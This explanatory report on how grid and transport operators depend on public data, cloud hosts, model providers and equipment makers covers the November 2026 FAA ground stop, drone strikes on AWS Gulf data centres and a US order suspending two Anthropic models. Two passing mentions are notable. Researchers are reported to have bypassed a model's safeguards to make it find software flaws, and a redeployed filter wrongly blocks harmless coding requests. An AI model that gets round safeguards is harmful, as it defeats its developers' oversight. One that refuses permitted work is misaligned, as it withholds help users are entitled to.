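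The harm from the error depends on when planners find it. If they find it at 10:00, they can still start a plant that needs eight hours to warm up before a 19:00 peak. At 17:00 they can only use batteries and fast gas turbines, and ask large customers to use less. A feed that is 2 degrees too cold is usually less dangerous, because planners schedule 300 MW too much and the error costs only money. In a gas shortage, however, the company might need the wasted fuel later in the week.

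### Satellite time

GPS supplies exact time as well as positions, and some grid sensors use that time to compare the alternating current at distant substations at the same instant. On a 60 Hz grid, the current completes 60 cycles of 360 degrees every second, so a timing error of one microsecond shifts the measured angle by 360 × 60 × 0.000001, or about 0.02 degrees.

In January 2016 US Air Force staff made a mistake while retiring an old GPS satellite, and several others began to broadcast time wrong by about 13 microseconds. That error would shift a measured phase angle by about 0.28 degrees, which most grid software can tolerate, but telecommunications equipment raised alarms for hours.

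Galileo, which is run separately from GPS, gives operators a second source of positioning and timing. It has had its own failures, including an outage of about a week in July 2019 after a fault in its ground infrastructure. A receiver that uses both systems can withstand a mistake in running either one, but it has much less protection against jamming because their main civilian signals share a frequency.

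### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

Maintenance caused the most disruptive recent failure of a public service. On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA halted nearly all US departures for almost five hours after a fault in the network that carries radar data and radio calls to air traffic controllers. The contractor L3Harris has run the network since 2002 and was replacing its copper lines with fibre.

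Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports the account that Bedford, the FAA's administrator, gave to Congress. On 21 October, technicians tried and failed to install a new router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A problem in the fibre line made the device hard to configure. On 13 November, a technician forced the installation through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with messages.

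The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. This rate destabilised the FAA's old equipment, although an ordinary web server can handle 250 requests a second. The disruption affected radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 en route centres and spread to several facilities that handle aircraft near airports.

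The FAA stopped departures at about 15:30 Eastern time. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely because controllers still had enough working radio frequencies and radar feeds to track and talk to them. Medical, police and military flights continued. Investigators traced the excess traffic to El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both, and flights resumed at 20:15.

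Figures for the disruption vary with the period and method. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and noted that the ground stop did not directly cause them all. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted about 18,000 from 13 to 16 November, according to Inquisitr. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reported 1.5 million affected passengers. Airlines were still cancelling flights two days later because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Cartwright's *FAA Ground Stop* (2026) reported more than 1,400 cancellations that Sunday.

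Airlines could still do anything that did not require a take-off. *FAA ground stop* (King, 2026) described how they waived fees and moved passengers to later flights. American Airlines, for example, let eligible customers rebook for any day up to 17 November. Airlines could also use their planning software to draw up new schedules, but they had to guess when the FAA would reopen the airspace.

#### What investigators have established

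The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack, and the later testimony supports this. The FAA, the Department of Transportation and L3Harris all trace the flood to equipment that the contractor was upgrading, but they disagree about why the upgrade went wrong.

In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse. It had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the El Dorado device, replied that the device had worked exactly as the installer configured it. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported that HPE also denied being the manufacturer L3Harris meant.

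On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a data loop, and had monitored the network inadequately. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy also admitted the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company's testing, installation and monitoring, including possible misrepresentations. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

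Crews had installed the same type of device at least 68 times without trouble, so incompatibility alone probably did not cause the failure at El Dorado. Something specific to that installation, such as the faulty fibre or how the technician configured the device, probably contributed. The earlier successes were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because if each installation had a 1 in 25 chance of failing, 68 successes in a row would still happen about 6 percent of the time.

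The FAA has switched off the function that spread the flood, both on the original routers and on about 60 similar ones. It has also paused further Juniper installations. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no announcement by 2 December that they had resumed.

This was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The 2023 stop followed a failure in the system that sends safety notices to pilots. Schaper (2023) reported in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* that contract staff had deleted files by mistake. AVweb's *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights (UPDATED)* adds that the same corrupted file was in both the main system and its backup, so the backup did not contain the failure. In 2026, a backup line also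 failed to contain the problem and helped to spread it.

#### What the ground stop means for AI tools

No investigator has blamed an AI tool for the ground stop, so it is not evidence that such tools are unreliable. Three days earlier, the FAA had announced the national expansion of SMART, its tool for predicting congestion, but the agency said SMART was unrelated to the outage and does not feed the air traffic control system.

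It does show that good advice is of little use when the service needed to act on it has failed. Even a perfect forecast of congestion would not have let any more airliners take off that afternoon. Airlines' own prediction tools would also have had little relevant training data, because there have been only two nationwide stops since the attacks of September 2001. A model trained on ordinary delays has no good basis for estimating how long a total halt will last or where the crews will be when it ends.

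### How public services weaken in a crisis

Public data services can fail for physical reasons, such as a storm, a missile strike or a severed cable. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene cut off the centre in Asheville, North Carolina, that holds much of the US government's weather and climate archive. Current forecasts continued, but anyone who needed the archive to retrain a model had to wait.

Disruption to one service can also weaken another. Airliners carry sensors that report wind and temperature to weather agencies, which lost most of these reports when the pandemic grounded flights in spring 2020. Satellites and balloons made up for much of the loss. A war that closed airspace and damaged ground stations would leave forecasters with fewer substitutes for the missing reports.

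Staff shortages usually cause harm more slowly. The National Weather Service lost nearly 600 people in the first half of 2025 and stopped or reduced balloon launches at about a dozen sites. It later received permission to hire up to 450 people. Losing a few balloon launches seldom ruins a forecast, but it removes some of the overlapping observations that would help if a satellite failed.

The FAA had 13,164 air traffic controllers at the end of September 2025, about 6 percent fewer than in 2015, while flights rose by about 10 percent between 2015 and 2024. That implies roughly 17 percent more flights per controller. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) takes the staffing and flight figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The economist Paul Krugman argued that workforce cuts contributed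 to the November ground stop, but EconoTimes found nothing in official documents to establish this. Concern about a shortage of specialists is better supported, because Duffy told senators that the FAA had struggled to hire people with the technical skills to supervise work like L3Harris's.

CISA, which warns US infrastructure companies about attacks, shrank from about 3,300 staff to about 2,400 during 2025. When the federal government shut down in October, the official plan was to keep only 889 CISA employees at work. At the same time, Congress let lapse a law that protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared threat information, and revived it only when the shutdown ended in November. CISA was therefore short of people to write warnings while companies had less reason to send it the information it needed to write them.

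During that shutdown, weather forecasters and air traffic controllers had to work without pay. Forecasts continued, but controllers became so scarce that the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. A tool that checked only whether its data feeds were running would not have detected the controller shortage.

Governments can also withhold or degrade data on purpose. Until May 2000, the United States made civilian GPS less accurate than the military signal. In June 2025, the Defense Department gave forecasters only days' notice that it would stop sharing data from a group of ageing satellites that help them see the structure of hurricanes at night. It postponed the cutoff and then dropped it.

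Overload is most likely when many users need a service at once, but a service can also fall behind when demand is normal. In February 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, sharply slowed its analysis of newly reported software flaws, and thousands of entries piled up in the database that security teams around the world use to decide what to fix first. Many teams also rely on a US-funded system for numbering flaws, which MITRE runs. In April 2025 MITRE's contract to run it was within a day of expiring when CISA extended it.

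### Whether private suppliers can replace public ones

Private suppliers offer what public agencies often don't, such as a guaranteed level of service and an engineer to call at night. Some also make better forecasts for a particular purpose. A supplier that knows where Regional Power's customers live can weight temperatures by location, which no national weather service will do.

However, suppliers that use the same public data have the same weakness as ERCOT's seven battery models. Suppose two weather suppliers each have a typical temperature error of 1 degree, which puts the demand forecast off by 150 MW. If their errors were independent, averaging the two forecasts would cut the typical error to about 106 MW. But if 0.8 degrees of each supplier's error came from public data that both use, and 0.6 degrees from its own methods, averaging would cut the error only to about 136 MW. (Independent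 errors combine as squares, so 0.8² + 0.6² = 1².) Adding more suppliers could never bring it below 120 MW.

The two suppliers would also agree with each other most of the time, and a planner could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

Some companies collect their own weather observations. WindBorne flies long-lasting weather balloons, and Spire's satellites measure the atmosphere by how it bends signals from GPS and similar systems. These observations add real information, but Spire's still depend on governments' positioning satellites. Flight-tracking companies have a similar weakness because they rely heavily on positions that aircraft calculate from GPS and broadcast.

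The case for private suppliers is stronger for threat warnings. Microsoft and Black Lotus Labs described Volt Typhoon using their own data on customers' systems and internet traffic, so they can add evidence that a government may not have. A private warning service that mainly repackages CISA's alerts adds much less.

Regional Power's cheapest independent source of temperature data may be a few dozen thermometers of its own. With them, it could find out by mid-morning that the public feed was 2 degrees too warm, while there was still time to start another plant. The thermometers couldn't forecast the next day's weather.

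## Dependence on cloud, model and equipment suppliers

Regional Power can buy its own thermometers, but its demand forecast still runs on another company's computers. Its outage assistant depends on more companies. A software integrator built the assistant, a second company trained its language model, and that company may rent servers from a third. Regional Power has a contract only with the integrator and may not know who the others are.

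| Layer | What it supplies | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Servers, power and cooling at one site | Drone strikes in the UAE, March 2026 |
| Cloud region | Several data centres that back one another up | All of Amazon's Bahrain region, April 2026 |
| Model provider | A trained language model, usually reached over the internet | US export order, June 2026 |
| Software supplier or integrator | The finished tool, its logins and its links to company records | Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, July 2025 |
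| Equipment maker | Inverters, meters, routers and controllers, with their firmware | Solar inverters disabled during a commercial dispute, November 2024 |

Most of these threats can reach more than one layer. A faulty update can stop a cloud region, a language model or an inverter, and sanctions can force either a cloud host or a software firm to drop a customer. A strike on a data centre takes down every model and tool that runs only there. The cause largely determines who can restore the service. Engineers can undo a bad update, but only a government or a court can lift a legal order, and nobody can recover data if the only copy was on a destroyed disk.

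### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides each of its regions into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should not affect the others. The UAE region has three zones.

At about 16:30 Dubai time on 1 March 2026, the day after the war on Iran began, what AWS called "objects" hit one of these zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the site's power and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A second UAE zone also failed, and a zone in Bahrain went offline on 2 March. The Stack noted that AWS took nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption to confirm that drones were responsible. Customers therefore had to decide whether to move their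 systems before they knew whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

Fire and water added to the damage. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* reports more than an inch of water in one building and more than a dozen server racks out of action. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), an analyst says that destroying some of the outdoor cooling units can shut down a whole site, so an attacker doesn't need to hit the servers.

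*Amazon Web Services under fire* explains that AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone, but not two at once. The third UAE zone kept running, but some services there were impaired because they depended on the damaged zones. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reports that at least 25 AWS services were disrupted and 34 degraded across the two regions.

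On 3 March AWS urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East and restore it from backups held elsewhere. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem among those that lost service. None of them is a grid or port operator. Data-residency rules required some customers to keep their data inside the country, so their only legal option was to wait rather than follow AWS's advice.

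Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported further disruption in Bahrain on 24 March. In April, the loss of a second zone took the entire Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work on the other two UAE zones was continuing and that AWS would next update Bahrain customers in early 2027.

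Most customers had resumed operations in other regions long before that, using backups or data they could still copy, according to the AWS statement in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS did not say how many had failed to resume.

If Regional Power had kept its forecast only in the first UAE zone, it would have lost the model, the settings and the archive of past demand and weather. A copy of the model file elsewhere would have let it start forecasting again within days. But without the archive, it could not have retrained the model as the war changed how people used electricity.

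Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military, which runs some of its work on AWS. Amazon declined to comment on an Iranian news agency's claim that the Bahrain site was a deliberate target. If the claim is true, a bank or a utility can be exposed to attack because of who else uses its cloud host, and it usually cannot find out who that is.

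### How likely two backups are to fail together

Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate the risk of common-cause failure. In this model, *p* is the probability that a component fails in a given period, and β is the share of its failures whose cause also disables the backup.

Shared causes disable both components with probability βp. Each component also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and two such failures coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². Together:

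P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose that a zone has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any month (p = 0.01), and that one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1). The chance of losing two zones in the same month is then 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if failures were independent. A customer who relied on two zones would expect to lose both about once in 77 years rather than once in 833 years.

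Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared causes. Halving p, for example by buying better generators, would cut the probability of a double failure by about half, while reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut it by more than 80 percent, to about 0.0002. It is therefore often better to spend money on making a backup different from the original than on making both more reliable.

The UAE zones had separate buildings and power supplies, which keep β low for fires and power cuts. But AWS places the zones of a region within about 100 km of each other so that they can copy data almost instantly, and a single drone campaign can cover that distance. War therefore raises both p and β. If p rose to 0.1 and β to 0.5, the probability of losing both zones would be 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.05, nearly 50 times the peacetime figure. These values are invented, and nobody can estimate a wartime β from one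 war, but a β taken from peacetime records is likely to be much too low.

The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component it could affect, but the strikes left one of the three zones running. A customer who picked two zones at random would have had a one-in-three chance of losing both. Customers who used all three still had one, although it had to handle the work they had planned for three.

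β also depends on the threat. For a drone campaign in the Gulf, a backup in Frankfurt has a β close to zero. If a government orders the supplier to stop serving a customer anywhere in the world, β is close to one.

### The US order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic, a US company, released two language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

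Three days later, at 17:21 Eastern time on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

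Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. The requests began to fail at 21:59 Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message included an instruction to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. A person could have followed that instruction, but an automated tool with no backup model configured would have stopped working.

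The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic disputed the grounds, arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it complied, so the effect on customers was the same whoever was right.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a two-week interruption, but the loss lasted about 18 days according to Willison's log. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds later.

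Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks more requests and sends them to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. The filter also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. An outage assistant might therefore draw its answers from two different models, so an operator would need to retest it before relying on it.

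Because Fable 5 was three days old, few infrastructure operators can have depended on it. The effect would have been much greater if the order had covered a model that companies had spent a year building into their tools. The order would also have been hard to comply with if Anthropic had kept the service open to US citizens, because many control rooms and engineering teams include foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users themselves.

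### Nayara Energy's eight days without Microsoft

A foreign government's sanctions can cut off a company that has broken no law in its own country. Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day, about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity. It also has more than 6,000 filling stations. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49 percent of Nayara.

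The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products it had fully paid for, although neither Indian nor US law required this. India does not recognise sanctions imposed by the EU alone, but Microsoft does a great deal of business in the EU and has to follow EU rules there.

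Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, after a suspension of about eight days and just before the court was due to hear the case. It said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The court did not rule on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the services, so other companies have no precedent to rely on from this case.

The refinery kept running. It operated below capacity that summer, mainly because shipowners and buyers had pulled back after the sanctions, so the case is limited evidence of the effects of losing software. It does show that sanctions can disrupt a company's communications and its trade in the same week, when its staff most need to write to shippers, banks and customers.

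The services Microsoft suspended were not AI tools, but companies increasingly build AI assistants into the accounts that hold their email and files. An assistant that read outage requests from a suspended mailbox would stop working too, even if another company supplied its model.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft accidentally caused a much wider loss of the same services. In July 2026 it had installed a Windows fix on its gateway servers, which connect users to email and many other Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a defect that could freeze a server with many processor cores under heavy load. Microsoft's test machines had fewer cores, so its tests missed the defect, and the fix ran without trouble for more than three months.

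Three ordinary conditions exposed it on 12 November: reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic onto the gateways that handle email, and the daily peak in North America (Microsoft, 2026). Nearly 14 percent of total capacity was missing, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which drew on Microsoft's preliminary report and attributed the loss to an unrelated fault the day before. Microsoft's final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

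When servers began to freeze, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. Such failures can accelerate because each one adds load to the servers that remain. With 14 percent of servers missing, each remaining server carries about 16 percent more than usual. If half of those then freeze, each server still running carries about 2.3 times its usual load. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region also failed.

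EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reports that the incident began at 16:20 UTC. Restarting servers did not help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as it came back. Engineers could not reverse the update with their normal tools because it was months old. They began installing a correction at 07:20 UTC the next day and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Microsoft declared the incident over at 16:10 UTC, after 23 hours and 50 minutes.

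A recent mistake is easier to reverse. In July 2026 a faulty automated maintenance change cut network routes at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* reports that engineers began to reverse the change at 17:45 UTC, restored the network 41 minutes later and had all services running again by 19:41.

Kerravala (2026) reports in *Six days, six outages* that the November outage reached 74 countries and territories. It disrupted email, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and Power BI, which many companies use for dashboards. If Regional Power emailed its demand forecast to planners, they would have lost it even while the model was running normally in another company's cloud. The outage also affected Defender and Intune, which companies use to protect and manage their computers.

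Early reassurances from a supplier can be wrong. Office Watch first told readers that no email had been lost, but Microsoft admitted in its final report that some messages never reached their recipients (Slashdot, *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures*, 2026). A coordinator who emailed an outage approval that Thursday could not safely assume that the field crew had received it.

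### Equipment makers and remote access

Much of the equipment in power and transport systems stays connected to its manufacturer, which uses the connection to send updates and diagnose faults. The manufacturer can often use the same connection to change or disable the equipment.

Solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels to alternating current, have attracted the most attention because Chinese companies make most of them. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The article relied on unnamed sources and did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. No public technical report has confirmed the finding, so it is weak evidence of a hidden off switch.

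There is better evidence that manufacturers can stop equipment through ordinary, documented connections. In November 2024, solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere were disabled from China during a commercial dispute between the manufacturer Deye and its US partner, Sol-Ark. A year later Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a Chinese-made Yutong bus and found that the manufacturer had remote access to its battery and power-supply controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus, but found no sign that it had ever tried.

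A domestic manufacturer can also pose this risk. In 2022 several Polish trains would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. Security researchers hired by the workshop found code that locked the trains under certain conditions, such as a long stay at a competitor's premises. The Polish manufacturer, Newag, denied responsibility and sued the researchers.

Many inverters report their output through the maker's cloud. If the maker cuts that connection but leaves the inverters running, the operator stops receiving these reports, like the Polish grid companies that lost contact with their wind and solar farms. If the maker shuts the inverters down, the operator also has to replace their power.

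Attackers can try to take over an equipment maker's access to its customers' systems. In spring 2026 Itron, which supplies meters and software to utilities in more than 100 countries, disclosed that intruders had reached its internal systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). A utility that uses Itron's meters to forecast demand mainly needs to know whether the intruders could have altered readings or software before they reached customers.

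### Local hosting, second suppliers and open-weight models

Operators have three main ways to depend less on a single supplier. They can run a tool on their own servers, keep a second supplier ready, or use an open-weight language model, whose developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. The four cases suggest how much each would help.

| Case | Local hosting | Second supplier | Open-weight model |
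|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf strikes | Yes, if the operator's own site is safe | Yes, if the data is already outside the region | Only with working servers to run it |
| Order against Anthropic | No, because Anthropic does not release these models' files | Yes, after testing | Yes |
| Nayara's suspension | Yes, for email and files on its own servers | Yes, as with Rediff | Little help with email |
| Microsoft 365 outage | Yes, for tools that need no Microsoft login | Yes, on the same condition | Little help with email |

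#### Local hosting

Local hosting is cheapest for tools that need little computing. A demand forecast for one utility can run on an ordinary office server, where Regional Power could keep a copy of the model and its archive at little cost. Language models need much more memory. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 30 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on one specialised processor. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, which requires a server that can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

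Staff may cost more than the hardware. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them, minus holidays and sick leave. An on-call rota needs fewer people, but they may be busy with other systems in a crisis.

Local systems also fail. On 16 November 2026 a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware systems kept many customers from logging in or moving money for much of the day, as Kerravala recounts. In a war, the operator's own building may be in more danger than a data centre abroad. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could leave the country, and cloud companies then helped move large amounts of it out. The UAE customers, by contrast, had to keep their data in the country.

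The case for local hosting is strongest when outside connections may fail for a long time. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, CISA advises operators to plan to work safely for weeks to months without supplier support or cloud tools. A second cloud supplier cannot meet that standard, because the operator could not connect to it.

#### A second supplier

Distance is less of a problem for decision-support tools than for many other services. A forecast that runs once each morning is unaffected if its data takes an extra fifth of a second to reach another continent. Christian suggests that a company might run its main systems on AWS in the Middle East and keep an emergency copy with Microsoft or Google in Europe. This would protect against drone attacks and most faults at a single provider, but the company would have to pay for two sets of systems, and local law may forbid the foreign copy.

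But all three of those companies are American, so a US order could affect both the original and the backup. Two model providers may also rent the same cloud or take instructions from the same integrator. An operator can find such overlaps only by recording its suppliers' own suppliers. Contracts can require notice and the return of data, but they can't override a government order.

The second supplier may also have no spare capacity. After a regional disaster, many customers move at the same time, and one executive quoted by Haranas described computing capacity for AI as already scarce. Reserving capacity in advance solves this, but the operator pays for servers that are idle most of the time.

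Switching language models takes work because two models can summarise the same request differently. Regional Power would need to run both on a few hundred old requests and check whether each model found the known conflicts. The standby system can also cause failures. On 13 November, an outage at the business-software company Workday affected more than 10,000 companies. Kerravala attributes it to an unintended connection between Workday's disaster-recovery system and its live databases.

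#### Open-weight models

An operator that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its prices or is ordered to stop supplying it. The developer can't switch off the copy, and the operator decides when to change versions.

Model quality is probably a smaller obstacle than it was. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 in the disputed report. This was one narrow test, on code rather than outage requests, but summarising a request does not obviously need the most capable model.

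Using an open-weight model brings new risks. The operator has to arrange its own security fixes, and its engineers can't inspect the model file for hidden behaviour. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that restricts Chinese inverters may restrict these models as well. American and European companies also publish open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and several from Mistral.

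#### A choice for each tool

Regional Power can use different arrangements for its two tools. It should start with a local copy of the demand forecast, because the copy is cheap and losing the forecast could leave Regional Power short of power the next evening. The copy should receive its weather data by a route that does not pass through the main cloud provider, or the original and the copy will still fail together.

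The outage assistant mostly saves time, and coordinators can read the requests themselves if there are not too many. A tested second model from another supplier is probably enough for ordinary failures. A large server for a local language model would be worth its cost only if the company could not cope with weeks of reading requests manually.

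## Mapping what each tool depends on

To choose well between a local copy, a second supplier and an open-weight model, Regional Power needs to know what each of its tools depends on. A dependency map records the data, software, hosts, suppliers and people that a tool needs. The company probably already has pieces of one, scattered among contracts, network diagrams and the memories of a few engineers.

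### Starting from decisions

Mapping works better when it starts from decisions than from the asset list most companies keep for their accountants. Regional Power's asset list would include every server it owns and every licence it pays for, but it would omit the free weather data behind the demand forecast and would not show which servers matter on a cold evening. Starting from decisions avoids both problems because staff add an item only when somebody needs it to decide something.

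1. List the decisions that must continue in a crisis, who takes each one, and the latest time at which they can take it.
2. For each decision, list the tools that inform it, including spreadsheets and public websites.
3. For each tool, record its data, model, host, login service, network, supplier and the human skills it requires.
4. Ask what each of those items needs in turn, and continue until you reach something that the company can neither influence nor look behind, such as GPS.
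5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every backup.
6. Compare how long the company can manage without each item with how long it would take to replace it, and look for items that a tool shares with its backup.

Regional Power's list would include which plants to run, which outages to approve, how much power to import, and which customers to disconnect if supply runs short. It would leave out next year's prices, which can be set later.

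Interviews alone will miss some tools and information sources that belong on the map. A planner may mention only the demand forecast, but an engineer who watches a whole shift may see the same planner check a free weather site and phone a contact at the steelworks.

Tools can also depend on each other's output. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how AI forecasts of weather and renewable output feed into the tools used to plan and operate a grid. A wind forecast may therefore need its own entry even if no planner ever looks at it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to list their AI components and whatever relies on them.

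Some dependencies are circular. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that AI itself relies on infrastructure, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. If the data centre that runs Regional Power's forecast is in the company's own territory, a long blackout could shut down the forecast once its backup generators run out of fuel, and the company would have to reconnect its customers without it.

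Mapping ten decisions, with three tools per decision and seven kinds of dependency per tool, would require 210 entries. At an hour per entry, that is about five weeks of tedious work for one person. A small utility could begin with the two or three decisions where delay would do the most harm.

### What to record

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the forecast's cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Who runs it, and who at the company answers for it | Cloud provider; head of planning |
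| Legal jurisdiction | Every country whose government could stop the service | The provider's home country; the data centre's country |
| Update channel | Who can change it, and whether the company must agree first | Provider, without asking |
| Connection direction | Whether data only goes out or outsiders can also connect in | Demand data out, forecast back, no access to OT |
| Substitute | What staff would use instead | Local copy on an office server |
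| Time to harm | How long operations can continue safely without it | 5 hours on a winter morning |
| Time to substitute | How long until a replacement or fallback is in use | 1 hour |

A tool often needs more than one entry for jurisdiction. Nayara Energy lost its email in India because its American supplier had to follow European sanctions, so server location alone would have been a poor guide to the risk.

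The update channel should have its own field because two products from different brands may receive their software through the same channel. Engineers can also use this field to work out where to look when a tool's behaviour changes overnight.

It helps to note how the company knows each entry, because "tested in October", "the supplier told us" and "we assume" are very different grounds for relying on a backup.

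### Time to harm and time to substitute

A dependency needs action when its time to substitute exceeds its time to harm.

Supply-chain researchers use a similar test. David Simchi-Levi of MIT and colleagues compared "time to survive" with "time to recover" for Ford's parts suppliers. They found that losing some suppliers on which Ford spent relatively little would be among the most damaging disruptions. The same may well be true of decision-support tools, where a free data feed can matter more than an expensive licence.

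Regional Power's forecast arrives at 06:00, and planners use it to confirm that day's plants and schedule the next day's. On a cold day the slowest plant needs eight hours to warm up for the 19:00 peak, so planners must order its start by 11:00. They have five hours before that deadline if the 06:00 forecast does not arrive, but 23 hours before the next one if the service fails at noon. The map should record five hours, because planners cannot choose when a crisis begins.

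Time to substitute is the sum of several delays:

time to substitute = noticing + deciding + switching + checking

For the local copy, these might be 10, 20, 20 and 10 minutes, or one hour in total. This is less than five hours, so the loss of the cloud host passes the test.

The same backup can fail the test when the advice is corrupted. If the weather feed reads 2 degrees too warm and planners take six hours to notice, the total delay is almost seven hours. By then it is too late to start the slow plant. A faster server would not help, because nearly all the delay is in noticing the error. The company should record separate times for loss and for corruption. Where the time for corruption is too long, better monitoring will usually help more than another backup.

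Sometimes harm builds up gradually. Suppose Regional Power receives 60 outage requests a day and coordinators can read only 45 without the assistant. If the assistant is unavailable, the backlog grows by 15 a day. If the company can postpone 60 requests before it has to delay urgent repairs, its time to harm is four days. A second model that takes two days to set up and test would be ready in time.

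These figures are estimates, so it is safer to record ranges and compare the shortest time to harm with the longest time to substitute. Suppose a tool's time to harm is between 5 and 24 hours and its time to substitute is between 3 and 8. In the worst case, harm would begin three hours before the substitute was ready, whereas comparing the midpoints, 14.5 and 5.5 hours, would show a nine-hour margin.

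A company that fails the test can shorten the time to substitute, such as by rehearsing the switch. It can also lengthen the time to harm. Regional Power, for example, could make it a rule to start the slow plant on any cold day when the forecast is missing. This would sometimes waste fuel, but planners would have until the afternoon to find another forecast. The company can also stop using the tool for that decision.

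A substitute that passes the test also has to last. A coordinator can work overtime for a week, but probably not for the weeks to months that CISA asks operators to plan for.

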